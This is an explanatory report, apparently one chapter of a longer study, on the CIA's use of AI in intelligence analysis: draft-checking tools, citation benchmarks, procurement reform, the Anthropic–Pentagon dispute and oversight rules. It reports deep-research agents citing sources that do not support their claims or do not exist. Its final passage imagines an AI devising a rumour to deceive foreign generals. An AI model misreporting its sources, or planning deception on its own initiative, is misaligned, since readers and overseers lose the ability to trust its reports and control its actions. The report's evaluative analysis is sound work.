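The US intelligence agencies' research programme REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online), run by IARPA, aims to build software that comments on an analyst's draft. The software is meant to point out evidence the analyst hasn't considered, including contrary evidence, and strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning. IARPA's *REASON* compares it to an automated grammar checker and says it is not meant to write complete reports.

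REASON is therefore close to two of the co-worker's tasks, testing conclusions and comparing drafts with the standards. If a draft concludes that the army is preparing for an exercise, a useful comment would be that the same units held their exercise only two months ago, with a link to the report. A comment such as "Consider alternative explanations" would be useless, since the analyst already knows to do that.

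An independent team was to test the software. The plan had three phases, each with several rounds of about 20 problems, according to GovCon Wire's *IARPA, Army Issue Broad Agency Announcement on Intelligence Analysis Report Program*. Each problem was to consist of a draft report and an analytic question. If a tool improved 14 of 20 drafts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent, so the team would have to combine rounds to get a firm answer.

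Proposals were due in May 2023, and IARPA planned to spend nearly four years on the technology, so the work could run into 2027. No results seem to be public. The manager was optimistic at the start, but IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* warned that there was "no guarantee of success".

### Citations that don't support the claim

Much more evidence exists on "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions, checking whether each link worked, whether the page was about the right subject, and whether it supported the claim. Another language model judged the last two, after the researchers had compared 50 to 100 of its decisions with their own.

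| Model | Link works | Right subject | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a few links and finds relevant pages learns little about whether the claims are right. In a report with 40 cited claims, about 9 would lack support at Claude Opus 4.5's rate and about 24 at GPT-5 Mini's.

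The models made a smaller share of supported claims when they were allowed to search more. When the researchers raised the limit on tool use from 2 steps to 150, the share fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The starting figures may be imprecise, because a report based on two steps probably contains few claims. The decline matters for the CIA because it wants AI to help with having too much to read.

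The scoring also calls for caution because it counted a claim as unsupported if the cited page didn't mention it, even if the claim was true. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which may be more than the model intended. The sample may also be smaller than it looks. The share of questions that each model answered with a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 questions per model.

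Other tests produced better scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two of them, each with 100 tasks. The first used doctoral-level research questions, and citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. The second, DRACO, used requests from users of the search company Perplexity, and the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality and 68 per cent for factual accuracy. The tests use different questions and rules, so the range from 39 to 94 per cent reflects differences in scoring as much as differences between the models.

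*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that readers could not use the citations in AI-written investment reports to verify 10 to 20 per cent of the claims. One report dated the end of a British competition inquiry into Amazon to February 2024, but the official page it cited gave 3 November. Another correctly reported that the software company Synopsys was buying Ansys for $35 billion, but cited a page that never existed. An intelligence service would need to catch both errors, although only the wrong date would mislead a policymaker.

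In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) had AI systems sort claims about policy reports into six categories, which distinguished, for instance, partly inaccurate claims from unsupported ones. The systems were right 48 to 54 per cent of the time. Guessing would score about 17 per cent if the categories were equally common, so the systems had some skill, but not enough to check a draft alone. The researchers recommended trying newer reasoning models.

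Checking claims one at a time misses some faults. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, list three that are specific to long reports. An agent may rely on the first source it finds and ignore another that contradicts it, fill gaps with material it didn't find in any source, or drift from the original question. A paper on the fuel trucks could cite every sentence correctly and still have the first fault if it left out the satellite images that show no new trucks.

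### Forty claims and one reviewer

Even a low error rate per claim can make at least one error likely in a long report. If a report makes 40 factual claims, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent.

A reviewer who corrects half the errors lowers each claim's chance of being wrong to 1 per cent. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. The number of flawed reports falls by less than half because some reports have two errors and the reviewer corrects only one.

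In an experiment by Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the best AI system caught 71 of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Applied to the 40 claims, the two better results would look like this:

| Share of errors caught | Average errors left per report | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 55% |
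| 50% | 0.40 | 33% |
| 71% | 0.23 | 21% |
| 93% | 0.06 | 5% |

If a second reviewer independently caught half of what the first missed, the share missed would fall from 33 per cent to about 17. If both reviewers overlooked the same things, it would stay at 33. Combining Litvak's systems helped so much because what they caught overlapped only partly.

Real errors also tend to come in groups. If the writer misreads one intercept, four claims based on it may all be wrong. For the same average number of errors, fewer reports would contain any, but those that did would contain more. The calculation also gives a misspelt village name the same weight as a false claim about a nuclear cargo.

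*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether an AI reviewer uses its checking time sensibly. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked AI-written briefs on company accounts and could look up one line of the accounts at a time. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and 100 per cent with nine. It was instructed to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking everything was worthwhile if more than 4.5 per cent of briefs were wrong. The reviewer checked more when the researchers told it that errors were more common, but not by the amount that would have minimised the total time lost.

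On those figures, checking all 40 claims would take two hours and be worthwhile if more than 20 per cent of reports contained an error, so at 55 per cent it clearly is. But this allows three minutes per claim, which is enough to look up a number in a table, and many claims in an intelligence report would take far longer. In the pilot study for *DeepFact* (2026), even specialists with doctoral-level training became slower and made more mistakes when checking AI research reports slightly outside their own field. Some claims could have taken hours each, and the researchers concluded that checking every claim was infeasible at scale.

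### What AI reviewers miss

Every system in Litvak's experiment missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. This is a serious weakness for checking drafts against the tradecraft standards, because several standards concern things an analyst might leave out, such as contrary evidence or an alternative explanation. A reviewer given only the draft can't detect that satellite images are missing, for example. It also needs access to the evidence, and has to search it for what the draft omits.

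Performance also varies greatly between systems. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with 177 errors inserted into astrophysics papers and 180 into machine-learning papers. The strongest systems found between 57 and 73 per cent of the subtlest errors. Two freely downloadable models tuned to review machine-learning papers found less than 3 per cent of all the errors, even in their own field. Describing a product as a reviewer therefore doesn't show that it can find mistakes.

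A reviewer can also raise false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers examined 316 mistakes flagged by an AI checker in 60 published papers and confirmed 263 of them (83 per cent). In a separate test, the checker found 60 per cent of 90 inserted mistakes. It found 67 per cent of those in formulas, its best result, but only 56 per cent of those in ordinary text, which makes up most of an intelligence assessment.

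The 83 per cent figure wouldn't hold for a document with fewer errors. Those papers had more than four confirmed mistakes each, whereas the report with 40 claims has an average of 0.8. If a reviewer catches half of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the correct claims, it will flag an average of 0.4 real errors and raise about two false alarms, so only about one flag in six would be right.

### Editing and the meaning of "likely"

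Editing for clarity may be the safest of the co-worker's tasks when it involves a single sentence, but long reports are harder. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found research agents unreliable at revising their reports over several rounds of feedback. Some of the feedback concerned only the format, and the researchers required that agents be able to follow it without changing the content. An analyst would also want edits for clarity to leave the content unchanged. If the analyst asks for shorter sentences and the program changes "the officer said fifteen trucks would arrive" to "fifteen trucks arrived", the paragraph is clearer but wrong. A program that compares names, numbers and dates before and after each edit would catch a changed number, but not this change of tense.

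Editing can also change how certain a judgment sounds. "An attack is unlikely" and "we do not expect an attack" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English, but only the first uses one of Directive 203's set terms for likelihood. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models rank such terms in much the same order as people do but assign them different, inflated probabilities. A model could be consistent and still miscalibrated, and neither using a larger model nor asking a model to explain itself reliably fixed the problem.

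People also vary in what they mean by such words, according to older studies cited in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026). In one study, people put "likely" at 72 per cent on average, and in another the middle half of answers ran from 55 to 85 per cent. Directive 203 defines the word as 55 to 80 per cent, which is close to ordinary usage. A co-worker can be given that definition and told to apply it.

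An AI system can use the approved terms and still get the probabilities wrong. Suppose it calls 100 events "likely" and 40 of them happen. If it were well calibrated, between 55 and 80 would have happened. Testing calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and the system must not have seen those outcomes in training.

### Checks a program can make

Some of the standards include requirements that a simple program can check, without any language model. The rest of each standard calls for judgment:

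| Standard | A program can check | Someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Every factual sentence has a citation, and the document exists | Whether the source could know this and has a reason to lie |
| Uncertainty | The draft uses the set terms and keeps likelihood and confidence in separate sentences | Whether "likely" fits the evidence |
| Information, assumptions and judgments | The draft labels all three | Whether a statement labelled as information is really an assumption |
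| Alternatives | The draft includes at least one | Whether it is the one that matters |
| Change of view | The likelihood differs from last month's paper and the draft mentions it | Whether the explanation is convincing |
| Accuracy | Nothing, until events settle it | Whether this is the best judgment the evidence allows |

Language models are most useful for tasks such as comparing a claim with the document it cites. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) gives an example. A surveillance report might record that a suspected spy drove through stop lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. An AI summary that says only that the suspect "drove evasively" replaces this information with a judgment. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, wants the tool to describe the driving first, then cite a source for the claim that such driving suggests counter-surveillance.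 If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion.

Testing a program on the harder standards requires an answer key, and people don't agree well enough to provide one easily. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people with experience marking essays score 64 intelligence-style reports on a rating scale that ODNI's evaluators use. The reliability of a single rater was 0.37, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging three raters' scores raised it to 0.61, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.90.

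*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, reports two experiments with postgraduate students in which 45 minutes of practice in small groups raised three-rater reliability from 0.29 to 0.61, though the second figure is based on only ten reports and is very uncertain. The students came to agree more on uncertainty and alternatives, but still disagreed substantially on the description of sources, the accuracy of judgments and the logic of the argument, which are arguably the most important standards.

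ODNI's evaluators have more training than students, and two of them score each product before a third checks the result. But the researchers used self-contained puzzles and expected real intelligence problems to be harder to score. If the CIA tested its AI co-worker against one experienced officer's scores, it would partly be measuring that officer's habits, so it would do better to use the average of several officers' scores.

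A high mark for tradecraft also doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that tradecraft norms have only a loose basis in the science of judgment, and that some recommended practices may make analysis worse. An AI system that learned to satisfy these norms perfectly could still forecast poorly.

### The 19 retracted or revised products

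The standards can be contested. After reviews by the President's Intelligence Advisory Board and by Ellis, Ratcliffe ordered 19 finished products retracted or revised in February 2026, though managers had presumably approved all of them when the CIA first issued them.

The three papers that the CIA released cover pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (January 2015, under Obama), the economic effects of contraceptive shortages in the pandemic (July 2020, in Trump's first term), and women's role in white violent extremism (October 2021, under Biden). Ratcliffe said there was "absolutely no room for bias". In its announcement, the agency cited poor tradecraft and a lack of political independence, but did not specify which standard any of the papers had failed to meet.

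Supporters of the decision gave more specific reasons. The Federalist's *CIA yanks 19 docs compromised by leftist activism* (2026) objected that the three papers relied on left-wing media and advocacy groups, took sides in other countries' domestic disputes and fell outside the CIA's role. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, said he had sent such reports back for years because they "contain no intelligence", according to CNN's *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (2026).

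Warner objected that the recommendation came from political appointees. The Signal's *CIA retracts intelligence reports, citing political bias* (2026) noted that the board's members included the former Republican congressman Devin Nunes and Katie Miller, the wife of Trump's adviser Stephen Miller. Stabile defended the substance of the paper on extremism. International Business Times UK's *CIA Bias* (2026) reported the objection that the contraception paper came from Trump's first administration, so his allies were accusing his own government of political slant. That makes a simple partisan motive less likely, but doesn't show that the paper was good.

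An AI co-worker could have helped with only a small part of this dispute, by counting how many of the 2015 paper's sources were advocacy groups. Whether relying on such groups is a fault depends on what other sources were available. In a country whose newspapers can't write freely about gay people, an advocacy group may be the best source. A program also can't settle whether contraceptive shortages are a proper subject for the CIA.

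A checker tuned on the 19 products would reproduce the advisory board's view of political independence if the CIA used them as examples of bad work, or Stabile's view if it used them as examples of good work. Either way, the checker would apply that view consistently to thousands of drafts, and analysts might take its results as neutral because they came from a machine.

### From public documents to secret sources

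The results on citations apply only partly to an AI co-worker on a classified network, which would cite an organisation's internal documents. Onweller and colleagues did not test systems that do this. Citations to documents that don't exist should be a much smaller problem in a closed archive, because every document can have a number and a simple program can reject any citation without a match. The archive's documents also don't vanish or change as web pages do.

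If a reviewer is allowed to read a classified document, checking whether it supports a claim should work much as it does with public documents. But agencies restrict access to protect their sources, so reviewers can't always read the document. For example, a reviewer who is told only that a report came from "a source with indirect access" can't find out that the source was a supply officer's cousin.

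The largest difference is probably in judging the source itself. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found that no existing test follows the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source. On the web, a model can often look for other accounts. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), a paper on misleading documents that lead research agents to false conclusions, uses a model to search the web and decide whether each document is real or fabricated. The model should accept a document if it finds a real source that supports the central claim. A secret report from the only spy in a general's office would usually fail that test even if it was true, and a planted story repeated by several newspapers might pass.

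Results on omissions and calibration probably carry over better to the CIA's work, since they depend less on where the documents come from. The CIA can also run its own test. It has decades of finished assessments, many on events with known outcomes, and could delete contrary evidence from some, change numbers in others and see what an AI co-worker catches. It would need to include unaltered assessments to count false alarms, and have several people agree beforehand on how to score the results.

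## How CIA projects are bought, tested and overseen

After a tool does well in a trial, the CIA still has to buy it and clear it for use on secret material. The agency publishes little about how it does this, but Ratcliffe has outlined the process, and White House orders, court rulings and older laws provide some of the remaining details.

### From a request to operating authority

Suppose an office in the Directorate of Operations wants a more accurate program for transcribing Arabic. The office defines what it needs, and the CIA finds a company that sells such a program. The CIA vets the company, presumably checking who owns it, and agrees on a contract. Security staff then check the program for problems such as code that could send recordings outside the agency. If they approve it, the program gets operating authority and officers can use it for real work.

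Ratcliffe said in his June 2026 speech that before he took over, the CIA needed an average of "as long as 24 months" to buy a new technology for the whole agency. The security assessment took at least nine more months. The whole process often took three years or longer, and by then the technology was out of date.

The CIA announced a new acquisition framework on 9 February 2026 to shorten the wait. It centralises company vetting, simplifies software authorisation, and promises "clear pathways" for using the agency's special legal powers to buy quickly, though the announcement doesn't specify which powers. The work's leader is Efstathia Fragogiannis, who came from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and became the CIA's procurement chief in November 2025, according to Washington Technology's *CIA announces new acquisition framework to speed tech adoption* (2026).

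The CIA aims to complete most acquisitions within six months, but it isn't clear what the six months cover. In February the agency promised to shorten the whole period from defining a requirement to receiving operating authority, which includes the security assessment. If the six months cover that whole period, the agency wants to cut it from about 33 months to six or less. If they cover only the purchase, and the security assessment still takes nine months, the office that wants the transcription program will wait 15 months.

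The CIA also wants to be easier for companies to approach. Ratcliffe admitted that it hadn't always coordinated its contacts with individual companies, and said a new Office of Corporate Partnerships would give them a single point of access. On its website, the CIA invites anyone with an innovative product to write in and promises a reply within 45 days if it is interested. Slow purchasing had delayed the agency and limited its choice of suppliers. Many startups walked away because they found the process too slow and opaque, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Intelligence Community's Acquisition Revolution*.

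The CIA has not described any step that tests a tool's accuracy. Security staff could correctly conclude that the transcription program keeps every recording safe, even if it transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty". The office that requested the program may well test for such mistakes, but the CIA doesn't seem to have published a minimum score or said who decides whether a tool is good enough.

### Nearly 400 acquisitions

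Ratcliffe cited nearly 400 acquisitions completed in six months as evidence that the new approach works, and said they would previously have taken the CIA several years. The figure isn't a count of AI projects, and it covers roughly the first half of 2026, whereas Ellis's 300 projects most likely date from 2025.

The number of purchases completed doesn't measure how long each one took. Clearing a backlog of 400 requests that had each waited two years would produce the same count as handling 400 new requests in a few weeks each. The count also doesn't distinguish major systems from software licences for a single office.

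FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* reported that the purchases were made in the months since the framework's launch and that the framework was already delivering on the six-month goal. In his prepared text, Ratcliffe claimed only to be "moving towards" that goal. His speech came less than five months after the announcement, so if the six months he cited are exact, the count includes some purchases from before the announcement.

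Many of the 300 projects were probably small trials, programs that the CIA's own engineers built, or new uses for models it already had. If buying and clearing a new system took most of three years under the old timeline, the CIA can't have bought 300 new systems for the whole agency and tested them all in 2025. The framework came too late to affect the 2025 figure, but it could raise the next one.

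### The Directorate of Mission Systems

The CIA has also changed who runs its technology. The old Directorate of Digital Innovation housed the chief information officer, the chief data officer, the chief information security officer and the open-source unit, according to the CIA's *Intelligence in a Digital World*. FedScoop reported that its successor, the Directorate of Mission Systems, no longer handles the open-source work and that the Center for Cyber Intelligence has taken over its offensive hacking.

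The people who grant operating authority probably now work in Mission Systems. If so, they are no longer in the same directorate as the office that developed OSIRIS. That could make them stricter, because it is easier to reject a program that a close colleague didn't build. It could also slow approval, because the approvers and developers now answer to different managers.

Ratcliffe's drive to standardise data should make trials quicker. At present, engineers may have to adapt a program to each office's files before they can test it. With a common format, they could try the same transcription program on recordings from five offices and compare the results. That would also show whether a program that works for one office fails for another, a common problem in the public experiments on sifting and speech.

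### The dispute with Anthropic

In his April speech, Ellis warned against letting "the whims of a single company" limit what the CIA does with AI. Defense One reported that the agency was looking to use several suppliers. Ellis named no company, but the government was in a legal fight with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude language models, and an appeals court had ruled on it the day before the speech.

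The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions. By January 2026, its terms for the department allowed offensive hacking, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

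Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It believed that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal warfare on its own, given the harm a mistake could cause. It also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one.

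The government's main argument was that no supplier could hold a veto over the military. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on this, though he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits, which nobody would want to do in the middle of an operation. Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during a war, and complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

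On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because an adversary might sabotage those systems. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The company sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

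| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| By late March | Federal court in California | Blocked the measures temporarily |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | Federal court in California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | Upheld the designation under the second law, 2–1 |

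In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and she found no evidence to support the fear of sabotage. After delivering a model to the department's systems, Anthropic cannot see what users ask, change the model or switch it off. The government did not dispute this. The day after the department finalised the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Lin stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

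The appeals court in Washington gave the government much more latitude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court found "ample support" for the designation, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, apparently because she thought Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. (The Clearinghouse's summary has her arguing that it did, but that would be a reason to agree with the majority.)

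On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still open in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, both rulings stand under separate laws, so Anthropic has won against one designation and lost against the other.

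### What it means for the CIA's suppliers

The order in the California case doesn't show whether the CIA used Claude. Trump's instruction covered every agency, which would include the CIA, but the CIA is not among the agencies whose orders Lin found unlawful. Anthropic's two remaining restrictions would have had little effect on most of the work described so far. An office could have used Claude to translate the conversation about the fuel trucks under the Department of War's terms, but the CIA's terms, if it had any, may have been different.

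The designation could still affect the agency indirectly. Many companies that sell software to the CIA presumably also sell to the military, and one that removes Claude from its products to keep its military contracts would probably remove it for every customer. The trade association CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could make them a supply chain risk. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. As a result, some AI companies may accept the government's terms more readily, and others may choose not to sell to it.

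Ellis's answer is to use several suppliers, which reduces some kinds of dependence more than others. If one company prohibits a use, the CIA can give that job to another company's model, unless all of them prohibit it. If a company stops selling to the agency, a copy already running on a classified network should keep working, but it will fall behind newer models within months. A second supplier helps in that case too, but not much if both models run on the same company's computers. FedScoop reported that Amazon offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits for moving their systems to its cloud, at the summit where Ratcliffe spoke, and that the CIA would look to use the offer.

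An office that switches language models also has to test again, because two models with the same average score can make different mistakes. The new model may not handle the same dialects, or it may leave out different details. If the CIA tries every job with three companies' models, it will need roughly three times as many tests, and it might count each job as three projects.

### The rules for testing

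President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, and an accompanying framework set the main rules in October 2024. The framework barred agencies from certain uses of AI. For "high-impact" uses, it required extra safeguards such as risk assessments, realistic testing and human oversight. Agencies also had to inventory those uses every year for officials inside the government.

One of the prohibitions may have applied to the report that Ellis announced. Agencies could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without adequately warning readers that it was. The framework was apparently still in force when the CIA produced its report, in late 2025 or early 2026, so the report should have carried a warning if AI did all the work and it went to readers. The rule probably didn't apply if an analyst chose the sources or reached the conclusions. None of the accounts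 of the speech mentions a warning.

Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). That guidance almost certainly includes the framework, although NSPM-11 doesn't name it. The White House called NSM-25 outdated in its summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

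NSPM-11 requires intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and to remove unnecessary barriers. It also requires "rigorous" testing and AI systems that are reliable, robust and controllable. Agency heads remain accountable for ensuring that AI is used lawfully. The published text contains no rule about labelling AI-written reports, and no list of prohibited uses as specific as the old one. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies get little guidance on how to respect constitutional rights in practice.

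Much of the detail was to come later:

- By 3 September 2026, officials were to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, including what agencies must report, and a classified annex.
- By 3 October, agencies were to update their purchasing so that they could quickly take on advanced models from several companies.
- Also by 3 October, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing AI.

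Agencies had to speed up at once, but the common testing methods were not due for another four months and then had to be reviewed. In the meantime, an agency could use its own tests. The finished methods may be classified, so outsiders may never learn, for example, how many mistakes a translation program is allowed to make.

NSPM-11 also addresses the worry behind the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Officials must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law allows. The Director of National Intelligence is responsible for doing this for intelligence systems. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, for instance to test a product. With an exception, an office that relied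 on such a company's model would have up to a year to find and test a replacement.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* sets separate rules for security. It replaces older orders on protecting national security systems and requires these systems to be at least as secure as other federal systems. The CIA must still meet that standard when it authorises systems faster.

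ODNI's directive on AI and Directive 203's tradecraft standards are separate from NSM-25, and NSPM-11 doesn't name either as rescinded, so both presumably still apply for now. The directive on AI may change, because NSPM-11 requires the intelligence agencies to bring all their relevant policies into line once the new guidance exists.

Congress also sets some rules through intelligence authorization acts, which it normally passes every year. The act for fiscal year 2023 made the Director of National Intelligence responsible for policies on how the agencies acquire, develop and use AI. That gives ODNI's rules a basis in law that a new president can't remove with a memorandum, although the director can rewrite the rules. The acts also come with classified annexes, in which Congress can attach instructions to particular programmes, so the CIA's AI projects could be subject to conditions that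 the public can't read.

### Why the CIA publishes no list of its AI projects

Most civilian agencies have to publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI. The current instructions are in M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. An entry typically describes the tool's purpose and whether it is in development or in use. A similar list from the CIA would show whether Ellis's projects were trials, purchases or tools in daily use.

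The requirement exempts the intelligence agencies and national security systems. The CIA has also long objected to publishing this kind of information. In a contracting rule from the 2000s that the CIA (2017) later released, its procurement chief concluded that publicising all its contracts, even unclassified ones, could expose sources, operations or the capabilities of its systems. The agency therefore limits the number of companies it asks for bids.

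This concern is a reasonable argument against listing some projects, but a weak one against publishing totals. An entry for "transcription of Arabic speech recorded near air conditioners" would tell the army in the example where to look for the microphone, and an entry for an uncommon language could show which country had become more interesting to the CIA. But the agency could report, for example, that it ran 300 projects, of which 90 involved translation, 40 reached regular use and 150 ended, without naming a language, a company or a target. Ellis had already disclosed the total, and broad categories would reveal little more to an adversary than his examples did.

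The new policy on national security systems could lead to a public inventory, because NSPM-11 calls for as much consistency with M-25-21 as is appropriate. But the CIA could satisfy that request by giving an inventory to the White House or ODNI without publishing it.

### What Congress and the inspector general can see

The members and cleared staff of the House and Senate intelligence committees are best placed to check Ellis's figure. By law, the CIA must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of its intelligence activities. The committees can ask for the list of projects, the test results and the AI-written report, and press for answers when they authorise the agency's budget.

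Oversight depends a lot on what senators ask. The CIA probably wouldn't brief them on a two-week trial of a summarising program unless someone requested it, and 300 projects are too many for a small staff to examine closely. Senators could usefully ask which projects reached regular use and what error rates justified approving them. They could also ask which projects the CIA abandoned because of mistakes, since it probably isn't testing very hard if it can't name any.

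The CIA's inspector general, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, audits the agency from inside. The inspector general has access to its records and employees, and could sample the 300 projects to find out whether each was a real trial, who approved it and what happened to it. The director can stop an audit to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days. The inspector general's regular reports also go to the committees and are mostly classified.

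Defense One's report of the April speech includes no comment from the committees or the inspector general on the 300 projects. If either has looked into them, the findings would normally be secret. After Trump signed NSPM-11, Senator Elizabeth Warren, who is not on the intelligence committee, publicly called for hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI was leaving Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

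Courts are unlikely to provide the missing oversight. NSPM-11 creates no rights enforceable against the government, so someone wrongly flagged by an AI system couldn't sue simply because the CIA had skipped the testing the memorandum requires. Anthropic could go to court because the government had publicly singled it out and its business was at stake, but most people affected by an intelligence tool will never know about it.

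### Smart risks and slower tests

Ratcliffe argues for "smart risks" because, he says, no approach to new technology is free of risk. He has a good case against the old timeline. During a three-year wait for a program, officers work with worse tools or none, and recordings that a better program might have caught go unreviewed. By his figures, most of the delay came from purchasing, which took up to 24 months, and not from the security assessment, so the CIA could save a lot of time without weakening any checks.

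Some useful accuracy tests are quick. Suppose the transcription program gets an important number wrong in 2 per cent of conversations. A random sample of 150 recordings would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such mistake (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). If a linguist needs ten minutes to check each transcript, the test takes 25 hours. Skipping it would be hard to justify when that is such a small part of six months.

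Other tests are harder to rush. The linguist's sample won't show how well the program handles a dialect missing from the sample, or an army trying to deceive it. Testing a tool that helps draft key judgments requires many forecasts with known outcomes, to check whether events rated "likely" happen as often as the word implies. A six-month deadline might lead an office to approve such tools based on whatever it has measured by then.

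How much risk the CIA should take also depends on what happens when a tool fails. If twenty analysts try a summarising program and still read the original documents, a bad summary wastes a few minutes of their time. A program that drafts raw reports could expose a source by including one detail too many, and no later correction would undo that. The CIA could start testing the first kind of program with analysts within days, and hold back the second kind until it has tried hard to make it fail.

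Ratcliffe also promised that the CIA would correct course as it goes, which requires someone to notice mistakes. In the episode with the Chinese ship, an analyst noticed only just in time. When a filter discards an important recording, nothing alerts anyone to the mistake, so people would have to keep checking random samples of what it rejects for as long as the tool is in use. Ratcliffe didn't mention such checks in his speech, though he was talking to suppliers and had little reason to.

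## What intelligence officers say about giving analysis to AI

How much checking the CIA needs to do depends on which parts of the work it gives to AI, and people who have done that work disagree about this. Several have made their case in the CIA's journal, Studies in Intelligence (2026). Its articles carry a notice that the opinions are the author's own, so they don't represent the agency's position. A board of current and former intelligence officers accepts articles it thinks contribute to the literature.

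The authors rely mostly on experience and offer few measurements. Secrecy may be part of the reason, because the CIA reviews such articles before publication. An author who had seen a tool fail a classified test would probably have to leave out the result.

### Replacing the intelligence cycle

Grunspan and colleagues would give AI the most analysis. They argue that the intelligence cycle is too slow for the amount of data now available, and that combining AI's computing power with human judgment will produce better answers. They conclude that agencies should replace the cycle with teams of people and AI systems that collect, analyse and share information at the same time.

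They expect this to happen in three phases. In the first, AI takes over repetitive tasks and officers check its output. In the second, it collaborates with officers, who steer the questions and hypotheses. In the third, it monitors world events and develops strategies, while people concentrate on oversight, ethics and final decisions. In the fuel truck example, AI in the first phase might match the recording to satellite photographs. In the third, it might work out that the army's generals distrust one another, propose a rumour that would make them call off the exercise, and monitor how they react.

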